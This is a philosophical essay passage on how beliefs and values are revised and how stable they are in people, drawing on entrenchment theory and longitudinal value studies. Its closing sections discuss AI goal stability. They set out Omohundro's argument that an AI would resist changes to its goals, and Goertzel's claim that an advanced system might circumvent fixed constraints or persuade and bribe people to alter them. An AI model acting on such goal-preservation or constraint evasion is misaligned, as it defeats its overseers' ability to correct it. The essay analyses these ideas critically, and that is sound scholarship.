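The running club provides a similar example with numbers. Let p be "exercise is worth doing" and q be "running with the club is worth doing". Compare a woman who runs only for exercise with one who also runs for the company. For each of them, we rate how hard it would be to accept the alternatives to her present view. The entrenchment of a claim is the rating of the easiest alternative in which the claim is false:

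| | Runs only for exercise | Also runs for company |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of accepting "running is worth doing but exercise isn't" | 5 | 2 |
| Difficulty of accepting "neither is worth doing" | 2 | 5 |
| Entrenchment of "exercise is worth doing" | 2 | 2 |
| Entrenchment of "exercise or running is worth doing" | 2 | 5 |
| Does she keep running if she gives up exercise? | no | yes |

Both women value exercise and running, and both are equally attached to exercise. They still respond differently to losing it, so knowing what a person values and how firmly isn't enough to predict what she will do when she loses one of those values.

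### Nearly fixed without being a foundation

The theory implies that a claim is always at least as entrenched as anything that entails it. Since q entails "p or q", "p or q" is at least as entrenched as q. If q is more entrenched than p, then so is "p or q", and q therefore survives the loss of p. So if the runner's friendships are more entrenched than anything else she values, she can give up any of her other values without losing her friendships.

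This makes the friendships nearly fixed. She could still give them up if something counted directly against them, because the standard theory allows people to give up anything except a logical truth. But being nearly fixed doesn't make them a foundation, because they could get all their support from other values and need not support anything themselves.

The theory implies that some foundations can't be more entrenched than the values they support. Suppose someone derives all her other values from the principle that every pleasure is good. The principle entails that the pleasure of gossip is good, so she can't reject that judgment without giving up the principle, but she could give up the principle and keep the judgment. A foundation that entails the values it supports can therefore be among the first values she gives up. This doesn't apply to a foundation that supports other values without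 entailing them, as health supports exercise only with the help of a belief about medicine.

Some models do include items that a person can't give up. The encyclopedia describes Makinson's screened revision, in which a person accepts a new claim only if it is consistent with a set of core beliefs that are immune to revision. The core doesn't have to support her other beliefs, but it can prevent her from correcting them. If the guard's core included the belief that prisoners never suffer undeservedly, he would reject every report that a prisoner had, and would never have to reconsider how he treats them.

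The source of entrenchment is also unclear. Doyle notes that people may hold on to a belief because it is more specific, more probable, more recent or of longer standing, or because it comes from a better authority. These considerations can conflict, and many of them don't rank every pair of beliefs. He and Michael Wellman compared combining them to combining voters' preferences, for which Kenneth Arrow proved that no method meets a small set of reasonable conditions. A woman choosing between an old loyalty and a recent but stronger conviction faces a similar problem, and telling her to keep the more entrenched one doesn't help her.

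### How different the approaches are

Gärdenfors argued in *The dynamics of belief systems* (1990) that keeping records of reasons takes far more effort than it is worth, because people seldom have to withdraw a justification. He also thought that entrenchment might make such records unnecessary. The Oscar example suggests that we can work out which beliefs depend on which from the entrenchment ordering alone. Gärdenfors considered a definition on which p is a reason for q if anyone who gives up p also gives up q.

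Doyle replied that this definition fails when someone has two independent reasons for the same thing. If exercise and friendship each support running, the woman can give up either and keep running, so by this definition neither is a reason to run. The definition also allows reasons to go in a circle, as Gärdenfors recognised, so it doesn't identify which beliefs are basic.

Doyle pointed out that Gärdenfors had not compared how much computation the two approaches require. If none of the recorded reasons contains an "unless", the time needed to update a reason maintenance system grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs involved, so ten times as many beliefs would take up to a thousand times as long. The time needed to work with an entrenchment ordering can grow exponentially, so each additional belief may multiply the work. Updating reasons that contain an "unless" can also take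 exponential time. But if the ordering really contained the same information as the recorded reasons, it would have to change whenever a person's reasons did, and keeping it up to date would take about as much work as keeping the records.

Doyle argues that the foundations approach can imitate the coherence approach. Harman thinks people should keep their beliefs unless they have a special reason not to. A reason maintenance system could do this by recording an extra reason for each belief, one that supports the belief unless something has directly challenged it. If the woman had such reasons for running and for the friendships, she would keep both after the medical finding, as Harman says. She might even keep exercise, since the finding challenges her reason for exercise but doesn't directly show that exercise isn't worthwhile.

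He also notes that both approaches try to change as little as possible, and that neither has to treat the same beliefs as basic for every purpose. *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision*, written in reply to this exchange, shows that the two theories are mathematically equivalent.

Despite the equivalence, the two approaches disagree about the running club as first described. We can make them agree by adding reasons, as Doyle does, but a foundationalist about justification should object to the extra reasons. If nobody has challenged a value, that is a good reason not to worry about it, but a weak reason to think it worth having. With that kind of support, the guard could keep his contempt for prisoners just because no one had questioned it.

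Doyle's argument shows that a person's values can be equally stable under either approach, so we can't tell whether those values have a foundation just by observing which of them survive a change. The argument doesn't show that the values would be equally well justified.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly warns that models don't represent foundationalism just by distinguishing basic beliefs from derived ones, which a person holds only because they follow from the basic ones. Many researchers have taken such models to represent foundationalism, but coherentists can also accept that some beliefs are merely derived. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal politician, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob derives the second from the first because he believes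 that she will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob expects her not to.

### From beliefs to values

Much of this applies to values. A reason maintenance system needs only the reasons that connect its items, not their truth or falsity, so it can store desires as easily as beliefs. Facts and values can also belong to the same network, as in the running example, where a new belief about medicine removes a value. In a project on planning large-scale activities, Doyle (1994) treated revising plans when goals change as closely related to revising beliefs.

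The Gärdenfors and Makinson rule is harder to apply to desires. "Exercise or running is worth doing" makes sense as a judgment, but it isn't clear what it would mean to desire "exercise or running" more firmly than exercise. The theory also uses logical consistency to determine when something must be given up, but goals conflict only in practice, so a person can go on wanting two incompatible things for the rest of her life.

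Another difference is that values usually have degrees. In the second version of the running example, the woman loses one of her two reasons for running but keeps doing it. She might sensibly run once a week instead of three times, or suggest that the club meet at a café. A reason maintenance system can only accept running or not accept it. Entrenchment does have degrees, but it measures how reluctant she is to give up running, not how much time she should spend on it.

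Some formal work deals with preferences and rules rather than beliefs. *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences* (2022) sets out conditions that a rational change in preferences should meet, modelled on those for beliefs. *Preference and Priorities* develops ways to remove preferences, using a kind of model that researchers also apply to goals and obligations. The standard theory of belief revision grew partly out of work on changes in legal codes. Because laws can apply retroactively, a later model of legal change had to represent time explicitly. Maranhão et al. (2022) still list open problems in applying belief revision theory to norms.

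A theory of how ends change would also have to explain how an end can gain support of its own. The runner's friendships, for example, might gain such support if she joined only for exercise but came to enjoy her friends' company. Adding a new reason to the record represents the result but doesn't explain why she now has that reason.

Suppose that a year later a better study shows that exercise does improve health after all. If the woman still has her original reasons on record, a reason maintenance system will restore exercise, running and the friendships to her values at once. This is what we want for beliefs. But if she spent that year ignoring her friends, correcting a mistake about medicine won't bring the friendships back. She therefore has a reason to be slower to give up a friendship than a belief, even when the friendship seems to have lost its support.

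## How stable values are in people and in AI systems

Knowing what a person values, and how firmly, doesn't tell us which of her values depend on others. Psychologists can learn more by following people for months or years to see which values change together. If some values are a base for the rest, a change in the base should usually change other values, and the base should respond less when the others change. The base might also change less often, though it needn't, since someone can give up a principle and keep the judgments she derived from it.

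### Ten values in a circle

Much of this research uses a theory that Schwartz sets out in *Basic Human Values*. He defines values as desirable goals that guide people across many situations. He derives ten basic values from three requirements of human life: people's needs as biological organisms, the demands of coordinating with others, and the survival and welfare of groups. Conformity, for example, comes from the need to restrain impulses that would hurt others, since people otherwise can't cooperate smoothly or keep a group together. Self-direction comes from both an organism's need for mastery and the independence that social interaction requires.

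Nine of the values fall into four groups:

| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself), stimulation (novelty and excitement) | Conservation |
| Self-enhancement | achievement (personal success), power (status and control) | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | security (safety and order), conformity (restraint), tradition (respect for custom) | Openness to change |
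| Self-transcendence | benevolence (the good of people one knows), universalism (the good of all people and of nature) | Self-enhancement |

The tenth, hedonism, lies between openness to change and self-enhancement.

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motive, so the same action can often serve both, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict in practice. For example, an employee who objects to her manager's instruction can act on conformity and security by complying, or on self-direction by refusing.

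Researchers have found evidence of this arrangement in samples from 67 nations, though few samples fit it exactly. Local researchers in 18 countries also added items they thought the list had missed, but none measured an eleventh value.

In this theory, biology is meant to help explain why people everywhere recognise the same ten values, but it isn't the base of anyone's values. Schwartz (2022) says the values are likely to be universal because they help people cope with the three requirements. Everyone faces these requirements, yet people rank the values very differently. None of the ten is more basic than the others. Achievement and power are neighbours because working for a promotion can serve both, but people needn't justify one by the other.

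People's circumstances affect how they rank their values. According to Schwartz, they usually give more weight to values they can easily act on and less to those they can't. People whose jobs allow them freedom of choice, for instance, come to care more about self-direction and less about conformity. Power and security follow the opposite pattern. People who suffer hardship and upheaval value them more than people who live in comfort do.

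### What changes together

Until 2009, nobody had published a study of how a person's whole set of values changes. Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, measured the values of four groups of people twice:

| Participants | Average age | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 811 high-school students in and around Germany | 15 | 9 months |
| 129 students starting university in England | 20 | 1 year |
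| 119 students starting university in England | 20 | 3 months |
| 135 Australian adults | 39 | 2 years |

For each value, the correlation between people's first and second scores would be 1 if everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 if the first score did not help predict the second. The correlations ranged from .48 to .76 in the three student groups and from .26 to .58 among the Australian adults. The adults' lower correlations might reflect the longer interval, the different questionnaire or differences between the students and the adults.

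Correlations can be high even when everyone's values shift in the same way. On average, the German students gave more weight to power, achievement and self-direction at the end of the school year than at the beginning, and less to benevolence and universalism. If every student had changed by the same amount, the correlations would still have been perfect.

To study the structure of value change, Bardi and colleagues subtracted each person's first score on each value from their second. They plotted the values, placing those whose scores had changed together close to one another. The plots looked much like Schwartz's circle. When people came to care more about one value, they tended to care slightly more about its neighbours and less about its opposites.

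The changes didn't match the circle perfectly. In the three-month group, people who came to care more about stimulation tended to care less about hedonism, although the two values are neighbours on the circle. Changes in achievement fitted poorly in the one-year group. The two dimensions of each plot captured only 33 to 36 per cent of the variation, and they would capture about a fifth even if changes in different values were unrelated.

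Part of the pattern could also come from the scoring. In the three student groups, the researchers measured each value relative to the person's own average, so a gain in one value had to come with losses elsewhere. If the changes were otherwise random and the ten values had equal weight in the average, changes in any two would have a correlation of −1/9, or about −.11. Bardi and colleagues point out that this can't explain why the losses fell mainly on the opposite side of the circle. They seem right, but the scoring makes it hard to tell whether a person who cared more about power actually cared less about other people or only less in comparison.

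Bardi and colleagues think people adjust opposing values to escape repeated conflict. If the employee had recently come to care more about both conformity and self-direction, every objectionable order would bring the two values into conflict. After enough of these orders, she might let one of them weaken. Thagard and Verbeurgt's method settles conflicts between items in a similar way, but her change would take months and leave both values in place with different weights.

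But the same pattern could appear without any value supporting or weakening another. Suppose a man becomes a father and starts to care more about both security and tradition. He may value tradition more because he thinks it will keep his family safe, or fatherhood may have changed both values separately. His scores would be the same either way. The studies therefore show which values tend to change together, which a foundationalist and a coherentist could both accept.

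Life-changing events seem to affect how much people's values change. Bardi and colleagues asked the Australian adults which of 33 such events had happened to them, and scored each event from 20 points for changing schools to 100 for the death of a spouse. People with more points had changed their values more (r = .25), although the points account for only about 6 per cent of the differences between people. Age was less strongly related to value change. Tradition was the only value for which the points predicted the size of the change, and they did not predict its direction. Bardi and colleagues suggest that a shock might make one person more devout and lead another to abandon religion.

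With only two measurements, researchers cannot tell a lasting change from a temporary one. An earlier study that compared different groups found that the importance people placed on security rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and later returned to its previous level.

Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, followed 270 people between the ages of 20 and 28, measuring their values three times over eight years. The correlations between measurements averaged .69 over the first four years and .77 over the next four. For three-quarters of the participants, the correlation between how they ranked the values at the start and at the end was above .45 in the first interval and above .61 in the second.

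Changes in different values again followed the circle. On average, power and the self-transcendence values both became more important, though they are opposites. This is consistent with the circle, which concerns how one person's changes compare with another's. Everyone could come to care more about both power and other people, even if those whose concern for power grew most had the smallest growth in concern for others.

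Values are less settled in adolescence. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues studied 465 high-school students between the ages of 15 and 18. Over three years, the correlations between students' earlier and later scores ranged from .30 for acting independently to .56 for following rules. Students' overall rankings of the values had an average correlation of .66, but this fell to .45 when the comparison covered only how each student's ranking differed from the typical one. Some of the apparent stability in a person's values therefore comes from stability in what most people value.

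### Whether incoherent values change more

If people adjust their values to reduce conflict, those whose values conflict most should change most. Daniel, Bardi and colleagues tested this in *Value incoherence precedes value change* (2024), using 7,126 children and adolescents in 13 samples from seven cultures. They first measured how well each child's values fitted the circle. A child who cared a lot about achievement and very little about power fitted badly, as did one who cared equally about self-direction and conformity. They then measured how much each child's values changed over the following months or years.

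Daniel and colleagues found more change in children whose values fitted poorly with the theoretical circle or with the pattern in their own sample. Pooled across samples, the correlations between poor fit and change were between .15 and .20 for the theoretical circle and between .29 and .40 for the sample's own pattern.

This is the most direct evidence that coherence helps to keep values stable, but careless answers could produce some of the correlation. A child who ticked answers at random would look incoherent on the first occasion and would appear to have changed by the second, even if her real values had stayed the same. The difference between the two comparisons also suggests that a child whose values are unlike those of her classmates may change under their influence, rather than because her values conflict with one another.

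Even if coherence does make values last, it would do so whatever those values are. The prison guard's values may fit together very well, in which case his contempt for prisoners should be harder to change than the contempt of a colleague who also values kindness.

### Whether moral concerns come before politics

According to moral foundations theory, evolution gave people quick, emotional reactions to a few kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Liberals respond mainly to care and fairness, while conservatives give more weight than liberals do to the other three. On this theory, people's political views come partly from these reactions.

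Kevin Smith and colleagues tested moral foundations theory in *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (2017). They reasoned that if moral foundations underlie political views, people's foundations should be fairly stable and partly inherited, and changes in them should predict changes in politics. In data from Australian twins, people's scores on the foundations varied substantially over about two years. The researchers found little evidence that the scores were heritable or that changes in them explained changes in political attitudes.

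In *Are moral foundations heritable?*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who helped develop moral foundations theory, objects that the first survey asked only two questions about each foundation, while the measure of political views had 23 items. He compares this to judging whether two mountains have changed from a child's drawings of one and photographs of the other.

He checked the short scales in data from 28,596 people who had answered a longer questionnaire. Their average reliability was .53, compared with .74 for the usual six-question scales and .71 for a four-question version. Reliability is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Random error limits how stable a score can appear:

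highest expected correlation = √(reliability at first × reliability later)

If the first scale had a reliability of .53 and the second .71, the scores of people whose moral concerns never changed would correlate at only about .61. Smith and colleagues reported higher reliabilities for their short scales, but Haidt thinks the question format inflated these figures, because some people rate every consideration as highly relevant.

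In *Ideology Justifies Morality*, Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019) returned to the question with data from more than a thousand participants in a national American survey, over 400 Australians, and several hundred Americans recruited online. They measured moral foundations and political attitudes several times and compared how well each predicted the other. Political attitudes were more stable and, according to Penn State's *Political affiliation may help drive and shape a person's morals*, predicted moral foundations two or three times better than moral foundations predicted them. The researchers found no evidence that measurement problems explained the earlier results.

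Measurement can still create an imbalance of this kind. Imagine that people's moral concerns and political views never change and don't influence each other, but are correlated. Suppose the moral scale has a reliability of .74, the political scale has a reliability of .90, and scores on the two correlate at r = .45. To predict a person's later score on one scale, we use her earlier scores on both. In standard units, the weight on the other scale is:

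r × (1 − reliability of the scale we are predicting) / (1 − r²)

Politics predicts later morals with a weight of .15, while morals predict later politics with a weight of .06. Politics therefore looks about 2.6 times as influential, although neither influences the other. The political scores improve the prediction of later morals because they contain information about people's moral concerns that the less reliable moral scores don't capture.

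The calculation shows that Hatemi and colleagues need to rule out unequal measurement before they can conclude that politics comes first. It doesn't show that they were wrong, because the political reliability in this example is invented. Hatemi says that prediction doesn't prove causation, and he and his colleagues claim in their summary only "some evidence" that politics is the better predictor.

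Haidt's reply also weakens the theory's claim about foundations. He says that people's political identities can change while their moral foundations stay the same, just as owners can remodel a house without touching its foundation. On his view, certain political identities are only more likely to go with certain moral concerns. He adds that many items on the questionnaire measure judgments built on the foundations, not the foundations themselves. Both points are plausible, but they make it harder to say what result would count against the theory.

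If Hatemi and colleagues are right, people may justify their political commitments with moral judgments that those commitments caused. A woman might say she supports her party's tax policy because it is fair. If she would have thought a different policy fair had her party proposed it, her loyalty explains her judgment about fairness, even though she sincerely offers fairness as her reason. Knowing which values she uses to justify others would then be a poor way to predict which would change first.

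This wouldn't show that the woman's loyalty justifies her judgment about fairness, and most people would see her loyalty as a reason to distrust that judgment. People's values could also still have a psychological base. Hatemi and colleagues suggest that political ideology may itself be intuitive, emotional and influenced by genes, as Haidt and others thought moral foundations were. In that case, the base would be political ideology rather than moral foundations.

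### Why an agent would protect its goals

The question of what keeps goals stable also arises for AI systems, especially any that could alter themselves. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that such a system would usually have a reason to protect its goals. Suppose an AI system manages a forest and its only final end is to protect the wildlife there. It considers a change to its software that would make it want to sell timber instead. The argument goes like this:

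1. The system judges its options by its present goal.
2. If it wanted to sell timber, it would cut down trees that the wildlife needs.
3. So, judged by its present goal, the change would have bad results.
4. So it has a reason to prevent the change.

Schmidtz's Ulysses reasons in the same way, since he judges the loss of his desire to survive by the desire he has now.

The argument doesn't depend on what the goal is. A system that wanted prisoners to suffer would have just as much reason to protect that goal, so a system's defense of a goal is no evidence that the goal is worth having. The argument applies less well to instrumental goals, which the system should be willing to drop when they stop being useful. It also assumes that the system has no wish to improve its goals. If the system also wanted to find out what was worth pursuing, it would have a reason to allow some changes.

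An agent can have a reason to keep a goal and still lose it. Researchers call an AI agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal "goal drift". Tests of drift measure whether an agent keeps its goal, not how its goals support one another. An agent that kept its goal through a very long task might have one basic goal that supported the rest, or several that supported one another. To find out which, researchers would have to remove one goal and see which others the agent gave up. The medical finding provided this kind of test for the woman in the running club.

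### Fixed constraints and goals about goals

One way to prevent unwanted change is to make part of a system unchangeable. The computer scientist Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, doubts this would work for systems with human-level intelligence or above. He thinks such a system would often use its changeable parts to get around the fixed ones. It might also persuade, bribe or bargain with people or other systems to change what it couldn't change itself. And because human values are ambiguous and still developing, an exact copy of anyone's goals might not be coherent enough to be worth making permanent.

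Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude combines hard constraints with values that the company wants Claude to endorse on reflection. The hard constraints, like the protected core in Makinson's screened revision, don't have to support anything else, so they are not necessarily foundations. Goertzel's objection is most serious for a constraint that conflicts with the rest of a system's values, because the system then has a motive to evade it. The objection is less serious if the system also accepts the reasons for the constraint, but then the constraint's stability no longer depends only on its being fixed.

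Goertzel's own proposal is to give a system metagoals, which are goals about how to manage its other goals. Some are meant to keep its main goals stable. Others allow those goals to change, but only gradually. He bases the first kind on a theorem about rules that bring things closer together. Let F be the rule by which a system revises itself, and let d measure the distance between two possible states of the system. The rule is a contraction if, for some number c less than 1 and for any states x and y:

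d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y)

The theorem says that if the system keeps applying such a rule, it will approach a single state that the rule leaves unchanged. Goertzel applies this to probabilities over all the states the system might be in, but a single number is enough to show how it works. Suppose the forest system now cares about both wildlife and timber, and x is the weight it gives to wildlife. At each revision, it replaces x with 0.5x + 0.3:

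| | Start | After 1 revision | After 2 | After 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Second system | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

Both systems become stable, but neither keeps the goals it started with. A contraction leads to the same end point from any starting point, so a designer who wants to preserve a system's original goals has to build them into the rule. In this example, the rule sets the weight for wildlife at 0.6, and the theorem doesn't establish whether that is a good weight.

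Goertzel compares goal stability to reflective equilibrium, but the agents in Freivogel's simulations often reached different equilibria from different starting points. This could not happen under a contraction, which leads every starting point to the same equilibrium. Goertzel also uses Schauder's theorem, which makes weaker assumptions about the rule. It guarantees at least one stable state, but there may be several, and it gives no method for finding them, so he relies on methods that find approximate ones.

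The metagoal of gradual change limits how fast goals can change, which gives people time to notice a problem, but it doesn't limit how far the goals can eventually move. If each revision could change the weight on wildlife by at most 0.01, a weight that started at 0.6 could still fall to zero after 60 revisions.

Goertzel describes his mathematics as semi-formal and only sketches the proofs. He presents the metagoals as something for developers to experiment with and doesn't expect a complete solution. A familiar difficulty is explaining what keeps the metagoal itself stable. In his simplest version, the system tries to keep the metagoal the same while its other goals change. In a second version, the metagoal changes gradually too. In a third, the standard for judging whether a change is gradual also changes gradually. The simplest version stops the regress at the metagoal, much as a foundationalist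 would stop it at a basic commitment, although the metagoal only controls the other goals and doesn't justify them. The third is closer to Neurath's ship, because the system can eventually replace every part, including its way of measuring how much it has replaced.
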